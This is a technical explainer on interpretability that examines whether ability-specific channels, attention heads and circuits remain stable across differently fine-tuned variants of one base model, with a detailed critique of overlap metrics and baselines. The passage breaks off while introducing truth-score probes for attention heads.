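# Whether ability-specific components stay the same when one base model is fine-tuned in different ways

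## What would it mean for two fine-tuned models to share a component?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. Each resulting model is a variant, and a base model together with all its variants is a lineage. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters, has general chat, mathematics and code variants.

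Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work internally, can often identify the components of a model that a particular ability depends on. They want to know whether the ability depends on the same components in every fine-tuned variant. If it does, a developer might protect the arithmetic components while training a model on code, or copy them from a variant that is good at arithmetic into one that has become worse at it. If the components change with each fine-tuning, researchers have to study every variant from scratch.

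### Kinds of further training

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using a large body of text that usually comes from one domain. This training can be long. For example, Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Meta's Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, which *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts at 37.5% of Llama 2's own training budget. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) typically uses much less data. People or a stronger model write example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones, such as those that reach the known solution to a mathematics problem.

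LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts how the weights may change, and developers can combine it with any of these kinds of training. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and a rank of 8, that means about 65,000 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Even with so few adjustable numbers, the product $BA$ generally alters every row of $W$, so a LoRA variant can differ from its base in every component.

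### The parts of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two steps (leaving out normalisation) as

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

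Because the original input and every component's output are added together, the model's final score for each possible next token is a sum with one term for the input and one for each attention head and feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition in full. The decomposition is a large part of why researchers can remove or swap a single component's contribution.

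An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key weights determine how much each earlier token counts, and its value and output weights determine what information the head moves. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each output of the non-linear function is a neuron, and its value determines how much of one fixed vector the block adds to the residual stream.

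Researchers also work with finer and coarser units. An output channel is the single number that one row of a weight matrix produces. A direction is a combination of many coordinates, and an ability may depend on a direction even when no single neuron represents it. A circuit is a set of components and the connections (edges) between them that together carry out a task.

The number of components being compared depends heavily on how finely the model is divided. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects the top 1% of channels in Qwen2.5-7B variants, which is 17,505 channels, so the whole model has about 1.75 million.

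### Why head 3 of layer 21 has a counterpart in another variant

A label like "head 3 of layer 21" is only a position in an array of weights. In two models pretrained separately, the same label doesn't identify a shared component. For example, a feed-forward block computes the same function if neurons 5 and 900 are exchanged by swapping two rows of the first matrix and the matching two columns of the second. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such symmetries. Heads within a layer can also be swapped, because the layer sums their outputs, and the entire residual stream can be rotated if the surrounding matrices absorb the rotation. The random starting weights determine which of these equivalent arrangements a model ends up with.

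The units of two such models could be matched by what they do rather than by their positions, but often few neurons have a match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) correlated the activity of neurons over 100 million tokens across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs.

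Every variant in a lineage inherits the same arrangement of hidden units. Zhu and colleagues tested this by pairing the hidden units in each feed-forward block of one model with the most similar units of another, one to one, and checking whether the pairing followed the original order. Among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, all 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values, including those with Llemma, which was trained on 750 billion extra tokens. Comparisons between Llama 2 and four models from other lineages gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88, as expected by chance. Two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different starting weights also showed no such correspondence, so shared training data does not create it.

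*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) reports a smaller result of the same kind. An algorithm that matched units by their weights looked for the best reordering between two fine-tunes of one RoBERTa model and found that every unit was already in its place. Matching by activations did reorder some units, so the units with the most similar weights may not be the ones with the most similar responses.

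If a developer shuffles the units after fine-tuning, or prunes the model, as Meta did in deriving Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B, researchers have to match units before comparing them. For ordinary variants, it makes sense to compare the heads at the same position, such as head 3 of layer 21, although a shared position doesn't guarantee that the heads still do the same thing.

### Location, function and sufficiency

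The statement that two variants "share" the components for an ability can mean at least three things:

- **Location:** the same components matter for the ability in both variants.
- **Function:** the components do the same job in both.
- **Sufficiency:** the components are enough to produce the ability when the rest of the network contributes nothing specific to the task.

Papers often slide from one of these claims to another, yet each can be true while the others are false.

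A model can keep an ability while the components responsible for it change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed several models through pretraining and tracked the heads that carry grammatical number, which a model needs to make a verb agree with its subject. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 did nearly all of this early on, and a head in layer 13 later took over. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour had settled. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports something similar for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Heads joined and left the circuit while the underlying algorithm stayed much the same. Both papers compare checkpoints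 from the same pretraining run, not fine-tuned variants of one base model.

A component's location can also stay the same across models and reveal almost nothing about its function. Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. Disabling a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more when they used a different method to find the circuits. Much of what they had located was needed for every task. Two fine-tuned models might therefore both fail at arithmetic after losing the same feed-forward block because they fail at everything without it. Establishing function takes a separate experiment. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), for example, used patching to check that the heads of an entity-tracking circuit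 perform the same functions in fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two toy circuits to separate sufficiency from necessity. In the first, component C switches on only if A and B are both on. A is necessary, because removing it breaks the circuit, but it is not sufficient, because A alone can't switch C on. In the second, C switches on if either A or B is on. A is then sufficient, but removing it does no damage, so a researcher who relies on removal will miss it. Real models contain arrangements of this second sort. When researchers disabled one of the heads that supply the name in the "John and Mary" task, a backup head compensated. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. A head can therefore look less important in one fine-tuned model than in another only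 because the backup has become stronger.

Showing that a set of components is sufficient for an ability also doesn't establish how those components work. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that several incompatible circuits in one model may satisfy the usual tests equally well. A set that is sufficient in two variants might reach the answer by different steps in each.

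### How researchers find the components

Most methods give every component a score for the ability and keep the components with the highest scores, and the resulting list is called a mask. The methods differ in where the scores come from and in whether the scores show that a component has any causal effect.

Jin and colleagues use activation differences. They feed the same inputs to two related models, take the absolute difference between the two values of each output channel, and average it over the tokens of the answer:

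$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|a_{i,t}^{(1)} - a_{i,t}^{(2)}\right|.$$

The 1% of channels with the highest scores form the mask, and finding them takes only ordinary runs of the two models. Because the score measures a difference between the models, the mask is specific to that pair, and a channel that is very important but equally so in both gets a low score. A large difference also may not affect the answer, because a later layer can cancel it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined four models on six datasets and found that the size of an internal change was only weakly correlated with its causal relevance.

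Behavioural scores measure what a component visibly does. An induction head, for instance, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so researchers can score every head by how strongly it attends to that next token. Such a score is good evidence of a head's function but doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the head. Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from an internal vector. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak causal evidence and measures based on the size of activations as only correlational.

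To show that a component causes a behavior, researchers have to intervene on it. In ablation, they switch the component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure any drop in performance. Activation patching is more selective. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one component's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the experiment will not detect components that handle, say, English grammar.

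The direction of patching also matters. Patching activations from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from the corrupted run into the correct one tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Patching takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run. Gradient attribution estimates the result of patching without doing it. Edge attribution patching, the best-known version for circuits, multiplies the change in one component's output between the two prompts by how sensitive the final result is to the next component's input. This scores every connection in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, Zhang and colleagues recommend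 confirming the top candidates with real interventions. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

### Putting a number on stability

Suppose researchers localise one ability in two models from the same lineage and obtain a mask for each, containing the top 1% of that model's channels, or 17,505 channels. If 8,752 channels appear in both masks, the overlap, which is the share of one mask that also appears in the other, is about 50%.

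Many papers instead report Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either mask. Here that is 8,752 out of 26,258, or 0.33. Two masks of equal size $n$ and overlap $o$ share $on$ components and have a union of $2n - on$, so their Jaccard similarity is $o/(2-o)$. This is lower than $o$ whenever the masks overlap only partly, so the same result can look much worse when reported as Jaccard similarity.

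| Overlap | Shared channels | Channels in either mask | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 175 | 34,835 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 4,376 | 30,634 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 8,752 | 26,258 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 14,004 | 21,006 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 15,754 | 19,256 | 0.82 |

The conversion fails for masks of different sizes. If a mask of 100 components lies inside one of 1,000, the overlap is 100% of the smaller mask or 10% of the larger one, and the Jaccard similarity is 0.1.

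Both measures depend on the cut-off. A channel that ranks 17,000th in one model and 18,000th in the other counts as lost, though its rank has hardly changed. Correlating the scores of all components avoids this problem, but the correlation mostly reflects the channels outside the mask, which make up 99% of the channels in the example. The correlation can therefore be high even when the two models match poorly on the few channels that matter.

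A different approach is to test a circuit from the base model in the fine-tuned variant. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit in the variant and measure the share of the full variant's performance that remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, and it measures sufficiency. It can be high even if a new search in the variant would find other components.

However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in the ablation method alter the figure considerably. In the "John and Mary" task, replacing components outside the circuit with zeros means the circuit must include whatever determines that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages preserves that part of the computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes a known artefact in which averages inflate a circuit's performance relative to the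 full model. A circuit made up of the entire network would be perfectly faithful, so researchers also check minimality, which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines as whether every component in the circuit is necessary.

### Two baselines

An overlap of 50% means little unless we know how much overlap to expect if nothing is shared and how much to expect if nothing has changed.

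If both masks were drawn at random, each channel in one would have a 1% chance of being in the other, so about 175 of the 17,505 would match. The standard deviation is only about 13 channels, so even a 2% overlap would be far more than chance would explain. An ability could therefore lose most of its original channels and still have more overlap than expected by chance.

Chance overlap is also too lenient a baseline when a method favours certain kinds of component. In Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward blocks are about 4% of the components Li and Subramani considered but up to 41% of a circuit, and any two circuits with that bias will tend to overlap. The random controls in their ablation tests therefore match the real circuit in size and in its mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. A stricter baseline is the overlap between circuits for different abilities in the same model. Using EAP-IG,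 they found the component-level circuits of different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, whereas two random masks, each containing a tenth of the components, would score about 0.05.

The second baseline comes from localising the same ability in the same model twice, with a fresh sample of inputs. The network hasn't changed, so any disagreement is measurement error. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data this way and got a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Both runs have to use the same method, because different methods can pick out different components. When Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to one model and one task, the component-level circuits had a similarity of only 0.23. If two variants score 0.5 and the repeat on a single model scores 0.56, very little of the difference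 can be attributed to fine-tuning, whereas if the repeat scores 0.9, many components really have changed.

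## Do math and code fine-tunes show the same ability channels?

In January 2026, Jin and colleagues compared the chat variant of Qwen2.5-7B with the math variant and then with the code variant to find which output channels differed most when the models processed the same problems. On math problems in Arabic, 51% of the top channels from one comparison also appeared in the other, whereas two random selections would share 1%. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses a stable set of channels inherited from the base model.

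The overlap is real, but 1% is too low a baseline because both comparisons include the same chat model, which makes the two masks look alike even if the mathematics and code models have nothing in common. In Llama 2, the other lineage studied, the masks for mathematics, science and code are so similar that it's hard to call any of them specific to an ability.

### From two models to a mask

Jin and colleagues used the Instruct (chat), Math-Instruct and Coder-Instruct variants of Qwen2.5, at 7B and 1.5B parameters. They paired each specialist with the Instruct model of the same size. They also paired the Llama-2-13B base model with each of three fine-tunes: WizardMath for mathematics, WizardLM for code and Tulu-2-DPO for science.

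To find the channels for Arabic mathematics in the Math and Instruct models, for example, they ran both models on the same 1,500 Arabic problems and scored each channel by its average activation difference over the answer tokens. They then ranked the channels from all layers in a single list and called the top 1% ability-specific.

They did this for mathematics and science in 11 languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese. The mathematics problems came from the MetaMathQA dataset, with different problems for each language so that shared content wouldn't make the masks look alike. The science questions came from MegaScience, with 500 each in physics, chemistry and biology per language. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated nearly all the material. The Llama 2 models handle few languages well, so the experiments on them used only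 English, with 1,500 samples each for mathematics, science and code.

The channels come from every part of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 61% belong to the two matrices that expand the token's vector inside each feed-forward block. Another 9% belong to the output layer, where each channel is the score for one possible next token.

The score doesn't depend on whether either model can solve the problems. Qwen's mathematics variant is better than the chat variant at English mathematics and worse at Arabic science. The same procedure gives an "ability-specific" mask for both, even though training improved the first ability and weakened the second.

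### How large the differences are

A few channels differ far more than the rest. In the 7B pair of Math and Instruct models, about 99% of channels differ by less than 4.5 on average, while a few differ by hundreds. Jin and colleagues found the same heavy-tailed pattern in every pair, language and subject. The large differences are spread across layers and types of matrix, with slightly larger extremes in deeper layers and the output layer.

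Differences are much larger in the Qwen pairs, where they are typically around 1 and reach about 1,000, than in the Llama 2 pairs, where they are typically around 0.1 and reach about 10. Jin and colleagues attribute this gap to the amount of training. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the math models went through continued pretraining on more than 1 trillion tokens. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by SFT and preference training. The Llama 2 variants had ordinary fine-tuning on much less data.

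That explanation is plausible, but raw differences are a poor measure of how much a model has changed. If Qwen's activations are larger to begin with, the same relative change produces a larger raw difference. Dividing each channel's difference by its typical value would distinguish between the two explanations.

The score measures absolute change, so it also favors channels with large values in every comparison, whatever the subject. A channel with a typical value of 500 that changes by 1% scores 5, enough for the top 1% in the main Qwen pair, while a channel that doubles from 0.5 to 1 scores 0.5 and is left out of the mask.

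### The masks separate languages better than subjects

Jin and colleagues next compared masks for different abilities within the 7B pair of Math and Instruct models. The table gives the share of channels that two masks have in common.

| | English science | Arabic mathematics | Arabic science |
|---|---|---|---|
| English mathematics | 67.6% | 25.3% | 21.0% |
| English science | | 31.3% | 26.5% |
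| Arabic mathematics | | | 80.9% |

The masks mostly distinguish the language of the text. English and Arabic masks share only 21–31% of their channels, while the mathematics and science masks share 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. The paper describes the abilities as naturally disentangled because of the low overlap between English and Arabic. If a developer froze the English mathematics channels to protect that ability, most of the frozen channels would also be English science channels.

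Masks for English mathematics, science and code are even harder to tell apart in the Llama 2 pairs, where they overlap by 82–89% within each pair. Jin and colleagues attribute this overlap to components that all three abilities share, such as the output layer.

Other methods find much less sharing between subjects. *RACE* (2026) also selects the top 1% of neurons, but uses a different score, and compares the selections for mathematics problems, Python problems and encyclopaedia text. All three selections shared 26% of the selected neurons in attention and 8.5% in the feed-forward blocks. These figures are three-way Jaccard similarities, a stricter measure than pairwise overlap, but this doesn't explain the gap, because three masks that overlap by 85% in pairs would still score at least 61%. A more likely reason is that *RACE* ranks neurons separately within each layer and type of matrix,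 so one part of the network can't fill the whole mask.

*Weight Patching* (2026) uses a causal test that patches weights instead of activations. It compares six instruction-following tasks in Llama-2-13B and two newer Llama models, and finds that very few of the most important heads and neurons serve all or most of the tasks. This makes it less likely that Llama 2 uses the same components for everything, but it doesn't directly contradict the 82–89% figure, because the tasks aren't mathematics, science and code.

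### How well the masks agree across pairs

The main result covers one ability in two pairs of Qwen2.5 models. Jin and colleagues compared the mask from the Math and Instruct pair with the mask from the Coder and Instruct pair. They plotted four languages for each model size, none of them English.

| Model size | Language | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Arabic | 51.1% | 58.2% |
| 7B | Thai | 63.2% | 69.4% |
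| 7B | Bengali | 37.5% | 37.3% |
| 7B | Hungarian | 45.5% | 47.4% |
| 1.5B | Arabic | 47.4% | 50.2% |
| 1.5B | Japanese | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| 1.5B | Thai | 47.4% | 48.9% |
| 1.5B | Vietnamese | 50.7% | 49.8% |

For Llama 2 they compared the masks obtained by pairing different variants with the base model.

| Variants paired with the base | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-DPO and WizardLM | 76.8% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
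| Tulu-2-DPO and WizardMath | 81.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| WizardLM and WizardMath | 70.9% | 72.5% | 76.7% |

Every overlap is at least 37 times the 1% expected from random masks. Even so, replacing one model in the Qwen pair changes the mask more than changing the subject does. Within the Math and Instruct pair, the masks for Arabic mathematics and Arabic science share 81% of their channels. When the code model replaces the mathematics model, the new Arabic mathematics mask shares only 51% of its channels with the original one.

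### The chat model appears in both Qwen comparisons

Suppose a channel has an average value of 0 in the base model. Here are three ways its value might have changed in the variants.

| What happened | Instruct | Math | Coder | Math–Instruct difference | Coder–Instruct difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chat model changed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Math and Coder changed in the same way | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
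| Math and Coder changed in opposite ways | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

A difference of 10 is enough to put the channel in both masks, so it counts as stable in all three cases. Only the second is what we would normally call mathematics and code training acting on the same channel in the same way. In the first case, neither specialist's training affected the channel. In the third, the specialists moved apart, but taking the absolute value removes the direction.

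A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the overlap the first case could create. It assumes that each of the three variants has changed a lot on an equally small number of channels, and that these channels are unrelated across variants. A channel enters the Math–Instruct mask if either of those two models changed there, so about half the mask comes from the chat model, and those channels also enter the Coder–Instruct mask. The two masks therefore overlap by about 50%, even though the math and code models changed on unrelated channels.

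The overlap expected without any sharing depends on the assumptions. It would be 25% if the chat model had changed on only a third as many channels as each specialist, and about 10% if the changes followed a bell curve instead of having a heavy tail. The chat model did not go through the specialists' continued pretraining and probably changed less than they did, so the observed 37–69% may well include some sharing. But this baseline is probably in the tens of percent, in which case the 37% overlap in Bengali is not strong evidence of sharing.

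The Llama 2 pairs also share a model, but it is the base model. If the base differs from both variants in a channel, both variants have changed there, which is more informative. The change still may not concern mathematics. If both variants learned to answer like a chat assistant, they would differ from the base in similar ways on any question.

Researchers can avoid a common member by identifying the components separately in each model. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the image-reading Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and finds that 74.5% of all the neurons active in either model are active in both. This design has its own weakness, because a neuron that is active during mathematics may also be active during everything else.

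### Why the Llama 2 masks could agree anyway

Much of the agreement in Llama 2 could come from the output layer. The top 1% of Llama-2-13B's channels is about 25,800, and the output layer has 32,001. A mask that fell entirely within the output layer would cover about 81% of it, so two such masks chosen at random would overlap by about 81%. The measured agreement across pairs ranges from 71% to 84%.

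This doesn't prove that the masks consist mainly of output channels. Many of the selected channels may well be elsewhere, since Jin and colleagues found large differences throughout the network. But the calculation shows that the 1% baseline can be misleading when a method favours one part of a model. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives only 12%, because its output layer is almost five times as large and its masks are smaller. The output layer therefore can't account for most of the overlap in Qwen.

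Output channels are also weak evidence of where an ability is located. Adding the same constant to the score of every possible next token changes every output channel but leaves the model's predictions the same. Even when a change does affect predictions, a different token score usually results from computation in earlier layers, so comparing scores can show that two models predict differently but not which components cause the difference.

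The high overlap between subjects creates a further problem. To show that the agreement across pairs is specific to mathematics, researchers would compare it with the overlap between mathematics in one pair and code in another. The published figures put a lower limit on that overlap. The mathematics masks from Tulu-2-DPO and WizardLM share 76.8% of their channels, and WizardLM's mathematics and code masks share at least 82%. Even if the mismatches fall on entirely different channels, Tulu's mathematics mask and WizardLM's code mask must share at least

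$$76.8 + 82 - 100 = 58.8\%.$$

So matching the subject can add at most 18 percentage points to the agreement between these two pairs. It might add nothing.

### Large differences and important channels

Even perfect agreement would show only that two pairs of models differ in the same places, not that the models need those channels to do mathematics.

Jin and colleagues checked whether the selected channels were the ones whose weights had changed most. They ranked channels by the size of the change in their row of weights and compared the top 1% with the activation masks. In the main pair, Qwen2.5-7B Math and Instruct, the two lists shared only 3.8–5.6% of channels for English and Arabic. For other languages in that pair, the overlap ranged from 2.7% for Chinese mathematics to 21.7% for Hungarian mathematics. In the Llama 2 pairs, it ranged from 9% for WizardMath to 36% for WizardLM.

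They suggest that activation differences find channels that are important to an ability but that fine-tuning may not have trained well. There is a simpler explanation. For most channels, the output is the product of a row of weights $w$ and an input vector $x$, ignoring any constant term. If the second model has weights $w'$ and input $x'$, the difference is

$$w' \cdot x' - w \cdot x = (w' - w)\cdot x' + w\cdot(x' - x).$$

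The second term can be large even if the channel's weights are identical in both models, because earlier layers have changed its input. In that case, copying the channel's weights from one model to the other would change nothing.

Some of the mismatch may also come from how the weight changes are measured. A row with more weights tends to have a larger total change. In Qwen2.5-7B, rows in the last matrix of a feed-forward block have 18,944 weights, compared with 3,584 in most other rows. If every weight changed by the same amount, the longer rows would appear to have changed 2.3 times as much.

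Differences between a model and its fine-tuned version can also reflect the topic of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The researchers averaged the activation difference over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, then added that average back to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking inserted recipes into its answers to unrelated requests.

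This objection to the Qwen results is weaker than it might seem, because Qwen's math and code variants had far more varied training than the narrow fine-tunes in the experiment. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, and the researchers warn that narrow fine-tunes may poorly represent broader ones such as chat models. Still, the experiment shows that a large activation difference does not necessarily mark something the current task requires.

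A component can also be stable and important without being specific to any ability. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few activations thousands of times larger than typical. In Llama-2-7B they always occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, and their values barely depend on the input. Setting four of them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values had no noticeable effect, so they act as constants that the rest of the network relies on.

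These activations survive fine-tuning. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that they occupy the same two positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a variant that can process images. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B their size and direction stay nearly the same across tasks. They are far too few to fill a mask of thousands of channels, and in Llama-2-13B they occur only on the first token, which isn't part of the answer, so they don't explain the overlap that Jin and colleagues measured. But a search for components that stay the same across variants would rank them near the top.

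*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Masking the same three neurons in several variants of Qwen2.5-72B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from single digits to tens of thousands. Those neurons are shared and indispensable, but they aren't specific to one ability, since a model that can't predict text loses all its abilities.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

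Without training new models, researchers could compare Qwen2.5-Math with the base model and Qwen2.5-Coder with the chat model, so that the two pairs no longer share the chat model or any other. If the overlap for Arabic mathematics stayed near 50%, the shared chat model could not be the reason. For Llama 2, they could compare WizardMath with Tulu-2-DPO and WizardLM with the base model.

The comparison would also need to measure overlap across pairs for different abilities. If the channels are ability-specific, those for Arabic mathematics in one pair should match those for Arabic mathematics in the other better than they match those for Arabic science or Thai mathematics. Drawing the random masks from the same layers and matrix types as the real ones would correct for the output layer. Repeating the search in one pair with new problems would show the measurement error.

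To establish that the channels matter, which neither comparison would do, researchers would have to ablate the shared channels in both the mathematics and code models and see whether each loses more accuracy in mathematics than in other subjects. They should also ablate the same number of random channels from the same parts of the network. Jin and colleagues' transfer method, ACT, copies the weights associated with the selected channels between models, but that doesn't test whether two variants depend on the same channels.

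Jin and colleagues acknowledge three limits: the models in each comparison share a base, the masks depend on how well the chosen datasets represent an ability, and the experiments cover only mathematics, science and code. The dependence on datasets matters most for stability, because both pairs processed the same MetaMathQA problems. Some of the agreement may be specific to that style of problem and disappear with a different set of mathematics questions.

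## Do attention heads keep their roles after fine-tuning?

Attention heads allow a cleaner test than output channels because researchers can score a head by what it does in one model, then score it again in a related model and compare. Jin and colleagues scored each channel by the difference between two models, so every mask depends on both.

Two teams have compared attention head scores between models and their fine-tuned variants. One studied heads that copy information from a long input, and the other studied heads whose outputs differ between true and hallucinated answers. Both found that a model's scores correlate at above 0.75 with those of its fine-tuned variant when the test data match. However, most of these comparisons are between a model and its descendant, not between two variants of the same base. There is less evidence on mathematics and reasoning, and it is harder to interpret.

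### Heads that copy from a long input

Suppose a 50,000-token document contains one sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, and a user asks the model what that is. The model has to find the sentence and copy the relevant words into its answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced most of this copying to a few attention heads, which they named retrieval heads.

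To find them, they insert a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and ask a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes each token of its answer, they record which input token each head attends to most. A head gets credit for a needle token if the model is writing that token while the head attends most strongly to it. The head's score in one test is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens credited to the head}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}.$$

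For example, a head credited with 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. If it gets 4 and then 2 tokens in two more tests with the needle elsewhere in the text, its average is 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored zero.

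They then correlated the scores of three base models with those of their variants.

| Base model | Variant | How developers made the variant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | Continued pretraining on longer texts | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | SFT and RL from human feedback | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |

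A mixture of experts has several feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can make one from an ordinary model by copying its feed-forward blocks, but not its attention heads, and then training further. Wu and colleagues presume that Mixtral was made this way, and a correlation of 0.91 is itself good evidence that the two models are related.

Between lineages, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, these values don't show that unrelated models retrieve information differently. The comparison is still a useful control, because unrelated models would also correlate if retrieval heads tended to occupy certain positions in every model.

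Ablation confirms that the models depend on these heads. Ablating the top 20 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K reduced its needle-test score to 63.6, compared with 94.7 after ablating 20 random heads. Wu and colleagues (2024) report in an earlier version of the paper that ablating 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought the score of every model they tested below 50. Mistral-7B-Instruct also became much worse at answering questions about news articles and at solving problems step by step, which requires looking back at the question, but its performance barely changed when it answered the problems directly.

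The correlations make it likely that a fine-tuned variant still relies on the heads it inherited from its base model. A direct test would be to rank the heads in the base model and then ablate the top 50 in the variant.

### How to read a correlation of 0.84

Most heads score zero or close to it, so the correlation over all heads can be high even when the scores of the remaining heads are unrelated. Suppose two models have 1,000 heads each. The same 950 heads score zero in both, and the other 50 have scores spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, with no relation between a head's score in one model and its score in the other. The correlation is zero among those 50 heads but about 0.82 over all 1,000.

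A correlation of 0.84 is good evidence that the same heads retrieve information in both models, but it doesn't show that the strongest head in the base model is still the strongest in the variant. Heads that score zero in both models can't produce a high correlation by themselves, because unrelated models also have many of them. If each model had 50 equally strong retrieval heads out of 1,000, a correlation of 0.84 would mean that about 42 of the 50 were the same.

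These calculations assume a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, but Wu and colleagues call their figures Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it would give the many weak heads more influence. The overlap between two lists of top heads would be easier to interpret than either correlation.

There is a further gap between these figures and the question of whether variants share components with each other, because the published correlations include only one variant per base model. If two variants each correlate at 0.84 with their base, the correlation between them could be as low as

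$$2 \times 0.84^2 - 1 = 0.41.$$

It would be about 0.71 if the two variants had changed from the base in unrelated ways. Two models can each be more similar to their common base than to each other.

### Heads whose outputs separate true answers from false ones

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a head's output can be used to detect that an answer contradicts the text or image it should rely on. They gave a model a passage, a question and an answer that was either right or hallucinated. In one example, the passage included the fact that the actor Isla Fisher was born in Oman, and the question was which star of a film was born there.

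For each head, a probe is trained to predict from the head's output at the last token whether the answer is true. The probe's accuracy on examples held back from training is the head's Truth Score. Half the answers are true, so a head whose output carries no information about truth scores about 50%.

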